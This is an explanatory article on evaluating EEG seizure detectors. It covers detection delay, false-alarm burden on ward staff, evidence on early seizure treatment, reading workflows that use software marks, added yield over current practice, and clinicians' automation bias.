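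In a sample of 12 recordings, the strongest noise reduced the signal to a median of 27% of its normal size for SeizureTransformer and 15% for EEGNet. Later filters remove most of the slow noise but don't restore the seizure signal to its normal size. EEGWaveNet, which doesn't rescale the signal in this way, kept its sensitivity. EventNet doesn't rescale it either, yet its sensitivity fell from 0.64 to 0.24, so rescaling isn't the only reason noise lowers sensitivity.

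The noise also raised EEGNet's median detection delay from 13 to 37 seconds, but only ten of its original 196 detections remained. Under the mildest contact noise, 50 microvolts, EEGNet still found about 106 seizures, with a median delay of about 27 seconds. These medians cover different sets of seizures. If the noise mainly eliminated the quick detections, the median would rise even if the others came no later.

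The noise was artificial, and its strength was based on general knowledge of EEG equipment, not measurements on wards, so the test can't predict how often a hospital would see such failures. A developer can use it to find them before deployment, and a bedside device could check its electrodes and warn staff when the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the patient isn't having a seizure.

### Does earlier treatment help in convulsive status epilepticus?

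A quicker alarm helps patients only if quicker treatment helps them. Randomised evidence supports early drug treatment of convulsive status epilepticus. Paramedics who gave a benzodiazepine stopped more seizures before the patient reached hospital than those who gave a placebo. This shows that treating patients on the way to hospital is better than waiting, but not how much patients benefit from each minute saved.

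Estimates of how much delay harms patients come mostly from observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive treatment early or late. *Association of Time to Treatment With Short-term Outcomes for Pediatric Patients* (Gaínza-Lein, Sánchez Fernández and colleagues, 2018) followed 218 children at 11 US hospitals whose convulsive status epilepticus had continued despite at least two drugs or had required a continuous infusion. Of these children, 74 received a benzodiazepine within ten minutes and 144 received it later. Convulsions lasted a median of 91 minutes in the early group and 139.5 minutes in the late group. The late group also had low blood pressure more often.

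All seven children who died were in the late group. After adjusting for age, cause and medical history, Gaínza-Lein and colleagues estimated that late treatment multiplied the odds of death by 11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.43 to infinity. The interval has no upper limit because nobody in the early group died. Seven deaths are very few, and since two thirds of the children were in the late group, all seven would fall there about once in 20 times even if timing had no effect.

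Gaínza-Lein and colleagues point out that the groups may also have differed in other ways, since a fast first dose may be a sign of faster and more aggressive care in general. They found no clear difference in loss of function at discharge or in the length of intensive care, and they cite a study of 140 adults in which survivors and non-survivors had similar times to treatment. They say only a randomised trial could rule out hidden differences between the groups, though deliberately delaying treatment would be hard to justify.

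The study also excluded children whose status epilepticus was nonconvulsive from the start, which is another reason not to apply its results directly to EEG detectors. Staff can see a convulsion without an EEG, so a detector mainly helps with nonconvulsive seizures.

Williams and colleagues studied electrographic seizures in children before and after the new procedure. The first drug stopped the seizures in 27% of 41 children before the change and 67% of 21 children after it. Earlier treatment may explain the improvement, but the groups were small, and other parts of the children's care may also have improved.

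### Does earlier treatment help newborns?

Pavel and colleagues tested the effect of treatment timing in 69 newborns who received their first drug only after a seizure had appeared on the EEG. The data came from two European studies that also tested the ANSeR detector.

| Over the 24 hours after the first seizure began | Treated within 1 hour (21 infants) | Treated after 2 hours (33 infants) |
|---|---|---|
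| Median seizure time | 36 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Median number of seizures | 10 | 28 |
| Infants with status epilepticus | 14% | 42% |

The differences in seizure time and number were statistically significant, but the difference in status epilepticus was not. The groups were similar in cause of illness and in cooling treatment, which can protect the brain after a lack of oxygen.

But doctors had not chosen the timing at random. Among all the newborns with seizures in the two studies, those treated within an hour had longer first seizures (a median of 268 seconds, against 75 in those treated after two hours) and more seizure activity in the first hour. Staff probably noticed these seizures sooner. The late group may also contain too few mild cases, because doctors had little reason to start a drug if a baby's seizures had stopped by themselves within two hours. That would make late treatment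 look worse than it is.

Other studies of newborns have had conflicting results on how seizure burden relates to drug response. *Relationship of Neonatal Seizure Burden Before Treatment and Response* describes a study of 59 infants in which drugs worked less well after more severe seizures. In a registry of 534 newborns, those with status epilepticus or frequent seizures also responded less often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the heavy burden came before or after the first drug. In a trial of the drug bumetanide, infants with a higher seizure burden responded better.

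Even a proven reduction in seizure time would not show that children develop better. *Neonatal status epilepticus*, a 2026 review, finds growing evidence that seizure burden is associated with later impairment, including after adjustment for the severity of brain injury. But the underlying cause strongly affects both seizure burden and impairment, so it is hard to isolate what the seizures themselves contribute.

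In the randomised trial *Effect of Treatment of Clinical Seizures vs Electrographic Seizures*, doctors treated one group for seizures that they saw in the baby or on a simplified EEG display, a policy that a detector would make easier. In the other group, the display was hidden and doctors treated only seizures that they saw in the baby. At two years, the rates of death or disability did not differ significantly, and survivors in the hidden-display group had better cognitive scores. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, and it compared treating more seizures with treating fewer, not early with late treatment. Still, it gives reason to doubt that finding and treating every electrographic seizure sooner necessarily helps. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a 2024 review, concludes that the best time to start treatment remains undefined.

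### How to report delay

A median delay can make a poor detector look fast, because missed seizures have no delay and are left out of the calculation. EEGNet's median of 13 seconds on the Temple recordings covers only the 196 seizures it found. It therefore detected 98 seizures within 13 seconds, about 29% of all 340. EEGWaveNet found fewer than half of the seizures, so it has no median delay when missed seizures are counted.

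Developers can include the misses by choosing a time limit L and reporting:

timely sensitivity = seizures with an alarm within L of onset / all seizures

Here is an invented comparison of two detectors on the same 100 seizures:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures found | 90 | 60 |
| Median delay of those found | 40 s | 10 s |
| Middle half of the delays | 25–70 s | 5–20 s |
| Timely sensitivity, 30-second limit | 30% | 52% |
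| Timely sensitivity, two-minute limit | 85% | 60% |

Detector B would suit a monitoring unit where nurses need to reach patients during short seizures. Detector A would suit an intensive care unit where the remaining steps take an hour and a missed seizure may go untreated all night.

The limit should depend on the intended use. It is the latest time at which help would still be useful, minus the time staff need to provide it. If a newborn's seizure typically lasts 104 seconds and a nurse needs 60 seconds to reach the cot, the alarm has to sound within 44 seconds. If a hospital wants to give the first drug within ten minutes and needs six minutes to check the EEG and prepare the dose, the alarm has to sound within four minutes. Clarity's 90% alert can't meet that four-minute limit even if it classifies every segment correctly.

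Developers should measure the delay until a live alarm would sound, including all windows and confirmation rules. They should also set a maximum lead, such as 30 seconds, and list earlier detections separately, so that a false alarm already in progress doesn't count as a fast response. They must measure the false alarm rate at the same operating point as the delay, since lowering the threshold can make almost any detector faster.

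## How many false alarms can staff and patients bear?

A lower threshold makes a detector faster, but it also gives staff more false alarms to answer. Developers usually report false alarms per patient, while nurses answer the alarms of a whole ward. Alarm burden, the total load on the people who answer, therefore also depends on the number of patients and the time each alarm takes:

staff time per day = false alarms per patient per day × patients × minutes per alarm

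### One or ten false alarms per patient on a 12-bed unit

Suppose all 12 patients on a unit wear electrodes, and a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, including walking to the bed and checking the patient and the EEG. The detector finds 80% of seizures, and its false alarms come at random times.

| | 1 false alarm per patient-day | 10 false alarms per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the unit per day | 12 | 120 |
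| False alarms per eight-hour shift | 4 | 40 |
| Average time between them | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Staff time per day | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Chance of another false alarm during the five-minute check | 4% | 34% |
| Share of alarms that are true, at 0.8 seizures per patient-day | 39% | 6% |
| Share of alarms that are true, at 0.1 seizures per patient-day | 7% | 0.8% |

The higher seizure rate is realistic for an epilepsy monitoring unit. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) recorded 115 seizures in 3,530 hours at two Danish units, about 0.8 per patient-day. They left out seizures shorter than 20 seconds and those visible only in the EEG. The lower rate is hypothetical and represents a ward that monitors patients on weaker suspicion of seizures.

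Even if the detector with ten false alarms per patient-day found every seizure, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only from 6% to 7% at the higher seizure rate.

The time each false alarm takes matters as much as the rate. If a technician at a central screen can dismiss a false alarm in 30 seconds, 120 of them take an hour, the same as 12 that each take a nurse five minutes to check in person. The technician still has to interrupt other work 120 times, and someone has to be at the screen all night.

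### Do false alarms slow the response?

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many alarms that needed no action. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a review of seizure detectors, cites work on alarm fatigue and patient safety in intensive care. A seizure alarm there competes for staff attention with alarms from heart monitors, ventilators and pumps.

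*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units. Of the heart-rhythm alarms checked, 89% were false. On such a unit, one false seizure alarm per patient-day would raise the number of alarms by about 0.5%, and ten would raise it by about 5%. These counts don't measure how staff react to the alarms.

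*Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses filmed in a children's hospital took longer to respond when there had been more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so the alarms may not have caused the delay. For instance, a patient who sets off many alarms may also keep the nurse busy. The alarms came from heart and breathing monitors, and nurses might react differently to a rarer seizure alarm.

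Staff can fail to act on rare alarms too, so a low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee a response. Jeppesen and colleagues' equipment gave a technical warning when it lost the signal, which happened less than once per patient-day. Staff were trained to respond, but they didn't follow the protocol for eight of the 31 warnings, which led to three gaps of more than 15 hours. The warnings were so infrequent that fatigue from these warnings is an unlikely explanation.

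Of the 101 Danish patients, 16 asked to have the device removed early. Only one cited repeated technical alarms, while 14 cited skin irritation and one cited anxiety. But the seizure alarm was silent at night, and always silent for children under ten and people with intellectual disabilities. The patients also wore the device for only a few days, so families whose sleep it interrupts for months may be less tolerant.

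### Where the usual limits come from

Developers often aim for less than one false alarm per 24 hours. Shah and colleagues gave this figure when they explained the ranking formula of the 2020 Neureka challenge, writing that clinicians are "emphatic" about keeping false alarms low. They cited no survey or experiment for it. The formula was:

score = sensitivity in % − 2.5 × false alarms per 24 hours − 7.5 × (channels used / 19)

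Each daily false alarm therefore cancelled out 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity. Shah and colleagues based the weights on how well they expected detectors to perform on these recordings, not on how much harm a false alarm does. The best entry had a sensitivity of 11.4% with 0.99 false alarms a day, which gives 8.9 points before the deduction for channels. A baseline system from Temple University had a sensitivity of 35.6%, but with 17.2 false alarms a day it would score −7.5. It would have scored higher than the best entry if the penalty had been below about 1.5 points per daily false alarm.

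Rehman and Mun (2026), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol*, use a stricter limit of 0.5 false alarms a day, which they call the clinically acceptable rate. They tested their detector against this limit on stored recordings. Nobody had to answer those alarms, so the test can't show whether staff would tolerate 0.5 or two false alarms a day.

Both figures are better treated as design targets than as measured limits of tolerance, because neither paper describes an experiment that tests the limit. Researchers would have to run a detector at several alarm rates on comparable wards. They could then measure how quickly staff respond, how many true alarms they ignore and whether they switch the detector off.

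Developers also need a fair amount of recording to show that a detector meets either limit. If false alarms occur at random, a detector that raises none in 24 hours could still have a true rate of up to three a day, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. To support a claim of less than 0.5 a day, developers would need six days of recording without a false alarm, preferably from many patients.

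The same false alarm rate is also easier to bear in some settings than in others. For a patient at home who has one seizure a month, one false alarm a day means 365 false alarms a year and at most 12 true ones, so at most about 3% of alarms are real. Halving the false alarm rate raises that share to only about 6%.

### Four recordings with most of the false alarms

A detector's average false alarm rate can be tolerable even though a few patients have enough false alarms to overwhelm the people looking after them. Jeppesen and colleagues' phase 3 study is a good example. In this field, phase 3 means that the researchers fixed the algorithm in advance and ran it live on patients at more than one centre. The device is a chest patch that sends the heart's electrical signal to a smartphone, which checks it for changes in heartbeat timing that accompany some seizures. It suits only patients whose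 hearts react strongly to seizures, so the main results cover the 17 patients whose heart rate had risen by more than 50 beats a minute in their first recorded seizure.

In these 17 patients, the device detected 38 of 42 seizures and raised 90 false alarms in 880 hours. The average was 2.5 false alarms a day, but the median patient had 1.1. Four patients had 65 of the 90. If all the recordings had been equally long, those four patients would have averaged seven or eight false alarms a day, and the other 13 fewer than one.

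The way the device sets its threshold probably explains part of the difference. The threshold is 5% above the patient's highest reading in the first 24 hours, excluding seizures. So that this period would include some strong but harmless reactions, the researchers asked patients to pedal an exercise bike as hard as they could, do stressful mental arithmetic and, if they were adults, watch a horror film. Two of the four patients with the most false alarms had skipped the bike, so their thresholds may have been too low. Without those two, the average falls to 1.66 a day and the median to 0.6. But some patients will always be unable or unwilling to exercise, and a hospital can't leave them out.

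The nighttime false alarm rate of zero in the paper's summary is a median. The average was 0.5 a night, so some patients did have false alarms in their sleep. The totals also count all detections within five minutes as one alarm. Without that rule, the 90 false alarms become 102.

Jeppesen and colleagues checked the videos for the causes of false alarms. Twenty came during movement or a change of position, 17 as patients fell asleep or woke up, and 16 in the bathroom or on the way there. Another 12 came in the recovery period after a seizure, when a nurse may already be at the bedside and an extra alarm is little trouble.

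A developer who reports only the average false alarm rate hides how much the rate varies between patients. A hospital would learn much more from the median, the rates of the worst-affected patients and the share of patients above a stated limit. In this study, at least nine of the 17 patients had more than one false alarm a day.

Patients or carers could also cancel an alarm by answering questions on the phone's screen. While this function was on, the device raised 16 true and 57 false alarms. People answered 62 of the 73, cancelling 47 false alarms and confirming 15 seizures without a mistake. The paper's statement that the app cancelled all false alarms is true only of those 47, since the other ten false alarms got no answer. Cancelling also moves part of the burden from staff to patients, who have to stop and do a small sum each time.

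An earlier version of the algorithm adapted to each patient throughout the recording and needed no answers. It raised only 0.22 false alarms a day, but its sensitivity was 71.4%, compared with 90.5% in the phase 3 study. The patients differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much the adaptation reduced sensitivity.

### Letting patients retrain the detector

Patients' answers can also help train a detector to ignore certain patterns. *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), an October announcement from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which feedback from 13 patients cut false alarms by about 80%. Expert feedback cut them by another 2%. The announcement doesn't mention sensitivity, although the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make a detector less sensitive.

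The March version of *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of seizure detectors on 13 adults in an epilepsy monitoring unit. Despite the title, the study used ordinary hospital EEG equipment, with electrodes on the scalp in 11 patients and inside the skull in two. Before any retraining, the detectors found a median of 83% of a patient's seizures and raised a median of 0.58 false alarms an hour, or about 14 a day. When the software detected a seizure, a chat app on the patient's phone asked whether it was real. The software could retrain itself every three hours, and the researchers tested each new version on the part of the recording that had not been used to train it.

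The paper tests two sources of feedback:

| | Button presses | Answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| How patients gave feedback | pressed the ward's seizure button | answered questions about detections |
| Median fall in false alarms | 77.8% | 73.4% |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.109 |

Only six patients gave usable answers in the app, too few to rule out chance. The stronger result therefore comes from a button that monitoring units already have, and the researchers obtained it by replaying recordings afterwards.

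Goldblum and colleagues report that sensitivity stayed comparable to its starting level and did not improve. This suggests that the detectors didn't simply become less sensitive, but the evidence is weak. The starting figure came from only 11 patients, and sensitivity for the middle half of them ranged from 35% to 100%. A moderate loss would be hard to detect in a group this small and varied.

Patients also rejected more detections in the app than they confirmed. Of 58 detections, they confirmed nine as seizures, rejected 22, were unsure about ten and left 17 unanswered. Among the six patients with usable answers, the median share of true seizures labelled by the patient was zero. The detector was therefore learning mainly what to ignore. This is risky because people often don't remember their seizures, and wrongly rejecting a detection teaches the software to ignore similar seizures. As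 a safeguard, the system can send doubtful detections to a clinician. When Goldblum and colleagues simulated this with labels from EEG technicians, false alarms fell by 86.6%.

An 80% cut would reduce 14 false alarms a day to about three, which is still above both quoted limits. On a 12-bed unit, though, the total would fall from about 167 a day to about 33, saving staff about 11 hours of work a day at five minutes per alarm.

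### Choosing an alarm budget

If nobody knows how many false alarms are acceptable, a developer can report sensitivity at several false-alarm limits and let each hospital choose. For each limit, the developer lowers the detection threshold until false alarms reach the limit, then counts the seizures the detector finds.

*NeuroAtlas* condenses such results into one score, the average share of seizures found at rates from 0.1 to 100 false alarms an hour. The scale is logarithmic, so the step from 0.1 to 1 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100. Here is how two invented detectors would compare:

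| False alarms per hour | Detector A, average sensitivity | Detector B, average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 to 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 to 100 | 70% | 95% |
| Whole range | 60% | 63% |

Detector B has the higher score, but Detector A is much better at the only false-alarm rates a ward might accept. Even the lowest rate in the range, 0.1 an hour, is 2.4 false alarms a day per patient. Two thirds of the score comes from rates above one an hour, which would mean more than 288 false alarms a day on the 12-bed unit. The score is useful for comparing algorithms in general, but a hospital buying a bedside alarm needs the results at the lowest rates.

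The measure changes which models look best. On seven collections with about 9,000 seizures, it ranked them differently from AUC every time. A network with random weights, on which the researchers had trained only a simple final classifier, averaged 0.44 on the measure, and most of the pretrained models were within about 0.05 of that. Chance may account for some of the 0.44, because at 100 false alarms an hour a detector makes a false mark every 36 seconds on average, and *NeuroAtlas* counts any overlap with a seizure as a detection.

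A budget is easier to set in the unit that the people answering the alarms would use themselves. These budgets are invented, but the conversions show how far apart reasonable choices can be:

| Who checks the detections | Budget | Equivalent per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| A neurologist reading a 20-minute EEG | 2 false marks per recording | 144 |
| A neurologist reading a 24-hour EEG | 50 false marks per recording | 50 |
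| Nurses on a 12-bed unit | 6 false alarms per eight-hour shift | 1.5 |
| A family at home | 1 false alarm a week | 0.14 |

The nurses' figure also depends on how many patients wear electrodes. If only four of the 12 do, the same six alarms per shift allow 4.5 per patient-day. The rate per patient-day is still the right measure for comparing detectors, because it doesn't depend on the size of the ward.

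### Why offline reviewers can accept more

For software that only marks stored recordings, a limit of one false detection a day is probably far too strict. The marks don't interrupt anyone, and a reader can work through them in one sitting, often dismissing a false one at a glance. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges* that false positives per hour should be judged against the intended workflow. Their paper is about software that looks for spikes rather than seizures. They also describe a two-stage system in which fast software discards the obvious background and passes the remaining candidates to a slower model or an expert. The first stage should be judged by how many true discharges it keeps, how many candidates it passes on and how long they take to review. The same reasoning applies to seizure detectors,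 although the specific numbers don't, because spikes are much shorter than seizures.

In the SzCORE challenge, the winner found 37% of seizures with about one false detection a day, while HySEIZa v2 found 72% with 29. Patients in the challenge had about two seizures a day, so an EEG reader using HySEIZa v2 would check roughly 36 extra false marks for each additional seizure found. Many readers would accept that because the winner finds only about half as many seizures. But on a 12-bed unit with live alarms, false alarms at the same rate would send nurses to a bedside about 350 times a day.

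Readers reviewing EEG offline can also tolerate only so many false detections. A reader who checked all of STORM's 290 false detections a day would gain little over paging through the EEG without the software.

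## Does a detector make EEG reading faster or better?

How much time a detector saves an EEG reader, and how many seizures go unseen as a result, depends on how the reader uses its marks:

- In full reading with marks, the reader pages through the whole recording with the detector's marks on the screen.
- In marks-only reading, the reader opens only the marked stretches.
- In second-look reading, the reader goes through the whole recording without marks, then checks what the detector marked.

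### How long each way of reading takes

Let R be the time a reader needs for the whole recording without help, M the number of marks, and c the time it takes to judge one mark. Then:

full reading with marks = s × R + M × c

marks-only reading = M × c

second-look reading = R + U × c

Here s is the share of the usual paging time that the reader still needs when the marks are visible, so s is 1 if the marks don't make paging faster. U is the number of marks that don't coincide with a seizure the reader has already found.

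In *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection* (Bhagubai, Vandecasteele and colleagues, 2023), two readers needed about 56 minutes to read a 24-hour recording without help and about 8 minutes when they looked only at the detector's marks. The detector made about 43 false marks and one true mark a day, so each mark took about 11 seconds to review.

| Way of reading | Calculation | Time for 24 hours |
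|---|---|---|
| Without help | R | 56 min |
| Full reading with marks, usual speed | 56 min + 44 × 11 s | 64 min |
| Full reading with marks, a third less paging time | 37 min + 44 × 11 s | 45 min |
| Marks-only reading | 44 × 11 s | 8 min |
| Second-look reading | 56 min + 43 × 11 s | 64 min |

In marks-only reading, readers spend all but 11 seconds of the eight minutes rejecting false marks. Marks-only reading is still faster than unaided reading until the detector makes about 300 marks a day. Full reading with marks saves time only if the marks cut paging time by more than 14%.

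Marks-only reading is the fastest, but the reader can't find a seizure that the detector missed:

sensitivity of marks-only reading = detector's sensitivity × share of true marks the reader accepts

Second-look reading saves no time, but it can increase the number of seizures found, as long as the reader doesn't become less careful on the first pass because a check will follow.

### Seizures in long recordings

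Bhagubai and colleagues tested marks-only reading on 5,284 hours of recordings from 42 patients with focal epilepsy. The readers saw two channels of EEG from electrodes behind the ear. The detector, which also used the heart signal, found 196 of the 221 seizures (89%). But the readers accepted only 59% of the true marks when they saw the EEG alone, and 62% when they also saw the heart signal and heart rate. Even with the heart data, the detector and readers together caught only about 55% of the seizures.

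The electrodes may account for much of this loss. A specialist had identified the seizures from video and a 25-channel EEG, and a fifth of them caused no visible change even on that EEG. The readers read only one day of recording without help, so the sevenfold time saving is a rough estimate, and the study can't show whether they would have found more seizures by reading everything.

Adding the heart signal reduced the number of false marks the readers accepted from 6.5 to 2.4 a day and raised agreement between them from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.48. However, they misjudged about five more true marks in patients whose heart rate doesn't rise during seizures. In one case, both readers recognised a seizure from the EEG but rejected it once they saw a steady heart rate.

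A detector's marks may help more when seizures have a distinctive EEG pattern. Bhagubai and colleagues cite an earlier study of absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness. In that study, marks cut the time needed to read 24 hours of EEG from 1–2 hours to 5–10 minutes, and F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.87.

*Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* offers a better comparison of accuracy, because the same readers judged the same recordings with and without marks. Three epileptologists read recordings from 20 patients, ten of whom had seizures (24 in total). They received the 40 files in random order and didn't know that each patient appeared twice. By majority vote, they found an average of 61% of each patient's seizures without marks and 68% with them. False detections rose from about one every three weeks of recording to one every eight days, which is still very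 few.

The gain of seven percentage points may come from only a few seizures. The detector alone found 90% of the seizures, so the readers evidently rejected many of its correct marks here too. Some of the researchers worked for Epitel, which makes the sensors.

A hospital can also have readers review a sample of the recording along with the detector's marks. Reus, Visser and Cox (2020), in *Using sampled visual EEG review in combination with automated detection software*, tried this on 50 recordings from a Dutch epilepsy monitoring unit. Experienced readers looked at the first hour awake, the first hour asleep, the half hour after waking and every event a patient or nurse had flagged. They then checked Persyst 13's marks on the whole recording and wrote down a diagnosis. Finally, they saw what technicians had found by paging through the entire recording.

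That last step didn't change any of the 50 diagnoses, whereas the samples without the software would have led to a different diagnosis in three cases. The software made 81 false seizure marks in 1,170 hours, mostly during chewing or blinking, and the readers recognised most of them easily. It also marked a seizure that the technician had missed.

With 50 recordings, Reus and colleagues couldn't rule out that full reading would change up to about 7% of diagnoses. The readers also knew their own earlier diagnoses and may have been reluctant to revise them. The researchers expected the method to save time but didn't measure whether it did. Only six of the recordings contained epileptic seizures, while 29 contained spikes or similar discharges between seizures, so the result is stronger evidence about finding spikes than about finding seizures.

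### Evidence that concerns only spikes

Some of the most encouraging reading times come from studies of spikes alone. Ma and colleagues cite a test on 100 EEGs recorded outside hospital, in which readers who looked only at the detector's marks needed 2.4 minutes per recording and recognised 39 of the 42 that contained spikes. *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow* describes using software to help mark spikes before epilepsy surgery, so that doctors can estimate which part of the brain produces them. The software found about 77% of the spikes that people had marked, and using it shortened the review without making the estimated location less accurate.

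These results don't apply to seizures. A recording often contains many similar spikes, so a reader can miss a quarter of them and still reach the right conclusion. But a patient may have only one seizure in several days of recording, and missing it could change the diagnosis.

### Trend displays in intensive care

A trend display compresses hours of EEG into one picture, such as a coloured strip that shows how strong the signal is at each frequency over time. The reader looks for stretches that stand out and opens the raw EEG there. The risk is the same as in marks-only reading, even though the reader usually picks the stretches instead of the software, because a seizure that doesn't stand out goes unread.

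Moura, Shafi and colleagues (2014), in *Spectrogram screening of adult EEGs is sensitive and efficient*, had three neurophysiologists read 118 hospital recordings both ways. The neurophysiologists already knew the reported findings from the first half hour when they used the trends. Two more experienced colleagues read everything to provide the reference standard.

*Sensitivity of quantitative EEG for seizure identification in the intensive care unit* (Haider, Esteller and colleagues, 2016) used 15 six-hour EEG segments. Nine experts set the reference standard by reading the raw EEG, and nine others read quantitative EEG trends, with or without the raw EEG.

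In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, Koren, Herta and colleagues (2018) gave four experts 76 six-hour recordings and software that labels rhythmic and repeating patterns on a timeline. The table shows the times from both six-hour studies scaled to 24 hours.

| Study | What readers used | Minutes per 24 hours | Sensitivity for seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moura and colleagues | all the raw EEG | 38 | |
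| | trends, then selected raw EEG | 8 | 87% |
| Haider and colleagues | all the raw EEG | 76 | |
| | trends with raw EEG | 58 | 63–68% |
| | trends only | 24 | 51–67% |
| Koren and colleagues | pattern labels with raw EEG | 13 | 68–97%, depending on the reader |

Unaided reading took twice as long in one study as in another, so a percentage saving means little without the baseline reading time. Readers in the first study saved 79% of their time but missed about one seizure in eight. In the second, readers with both trends and raw EEG saved 24% of their time and missed about a third of the seizures. Using trends alone saved more time but doubled the false detections, from one every two hours to one an hour.

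Some of those misses reflect disagreement about what a seizure is. One recording contained 23 brief seizures among frequent periodic discharges. Readers who saw only the trends found 97% of the seizures, while readers who could also open the raw EEG found 52%. Haider and colleagues suggest that readers reclassified some seizures as periodic patterns after seeing the raw EEG.

The reading times in the study by Koren and colleagues are harder to interpret because readers had a limit of five minutes per recording, or seven at most, and nobody timed them without the software. Sensitivity was also measured per recording with seizure activity, not per seizure. Readers using the same display applied very different thresholds. The most sensitive reader recognised 97% of the recordings with seizure activity but correctly cleared only 68% of the others, while the least sensitive recognised 68% and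 cleared 92%.

Haider and colleagues also ran an older Persyst detector, version 11, on their recordings. It found only about a quarter of the seizures, so a reader who reviewed only the EEG segments it marked would have missed the rest.

### Added yield over current practice

Sensitivity counts every seizure that the detector finds, including those that staff have already noticed. Added yield counts only the new ones:

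added yield = seizures found by the detector but missed by current practice / all seizures

CURE Epilepsy's *Improving Staff Response to Seizures on the Epilepsy Monitoring Unit* (2018) describes a study that judged two detectors by the seizures they found that staff had not noticed, and by how much sooner they found seizures than staff did.

In *Automated seizure detection in an EMU setting*, Reus, Visser and colleagues (2022) ran three commercial packages on 286 stored recordings from adults and older teenagers. Nurses or patients had noticed 184 of the 249 seizures as they happened. A detector that found only the other 65 would have a sensitivity of 26%, but it would be far more useful than one with a sensitivity of 74% that found only those 184 and so added no new detections.

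| | Persyst 14 | Encevis 1.9.2 | BESA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures found, of 249 | 139 (56%) | 129 (52%) | 107 (43%) |
| Already noticed live, of 184 | 91 | 94 | 83 |
| New, of 65 | 48 (74%) | 35 (54%) | 24 (37%) |
| Median false marks per 24 hours | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Approximate false marks per new seizure | 13 | 57 | 37 |

Encevis and Persyst had similar sensitivities, but Persyst found 13 more of the seizures that nobody had noticed, while Encevis found slightly more of those that staff already knew about. The last row is a rough estimate because it applies the median false-mark rate to all 365 days of recording, and the study counted at most ten seizures per recording.

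How many more seizures the software finds also depends on how the hospital already reads its EEGs. Clinical physiologists who later read the whole recordings found 60 of the 65 unnoticed seizures. If the hospital replaced their reading with a check of Persyst's marks, it would find 48, 12 fewer. If it kept their reading and added the software, it could gain at most the five seizures the physiologists had missed, even using all three packages. These figures exclude any seizure missed by both the physiologists and all three packages, because nobody reread the unmarked EEG.

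Many of the seizures that Persyst missed were too short for it to detect. It found none of the six unnoticed myoclonic seizures, which are sudden jerks with an EEG pattern lasting only a second or two. It found five of the 11 tonic seizures, in which the body stiffens. Reus and colleagues therefore recommend reading the full EEG for people with intellectual disabilities and a history of tonic seizures, who often can't report their seizures.

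Kamitaki, Yum and colleagues (2019), in *Yield of conventional and automated seizure detection methods*, examined how each seizure was detected on a monitoring unit where Persyst software gave live alarms. They reviewed 133 events from 38 admissions, including attacks that resembled epilepsy but had another cause. Patients pressed the alarm button in 31.1% of all events, but in only 8.9% of focal seizures that impaired awareness or spread into a convulsion. The software detected 87.2% of those seizures and 76.2% of seizures visible only in the EEG. It raised a false alarm about every seven hours.

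The button was more useful for seizures in which patients stayed aware and for the non-epileptic attacks. The software and the patients therefore complemented each other, which an overall sensitivity for either wouldn't show. Nurses failed to recognise 11.4% of the events, mostly focal seizures with impaired awareness. But they already had the software's alarm, so we can't tell from the study how many more they would have missed without it.

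At home, patients usually record their seizures in a diary. *230 days of ultra long‐term subcutaneous EEG* describes one woman with electrodes under her skin. She reported 22 seizures, while software-assisted reading found 32, so at least ten were missing from her diary. Because diaries can miss this many seizures, even an imperfect detector can add a lot.

### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. This bias can lead an EEG reader to accept a false mark that they would have rejected on their own, or to miss a seizure because the detector didn't mark it.

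A crossover study can measure both. Each reader judges every recording twice, once with marks and once without, several weeks apart so that memory fades. Half the recordings come with marks the first time and half the second. Since the same person reads the same EEG both times, differences in skill between readers can't explain the result. The researchers then separate the EEG that the detector judged correctly from the EEG that it got wrong. Here is an invented result:

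| | Called seizure without marks | Called seizure with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seizures that the detector marked | 240 | 285 |
| 100 seizures that the detector missed | 70 | 50 |
| All 400 seizures | 310 (78%) | 335 (84%) |
| 1,000 non-seizure stretches that the detector marked | 10 | 40 |

The detector's marks raise the readers' overall sensitivity by six percentage points. But with the marks, the readers also find 20 fewer of the seizures that the detector missed and accept 30 more false marks. Reporting only overall sensitivity would hide both effects.

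Radiologists have already tested whether AI assistance makes reading scans faster or better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. The software marked a false finding on half the scans. With its help, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds and sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%.

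Where the software had made a false finding, inexperienced radiologists working alone were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the software's finding, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. Experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion they saw was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

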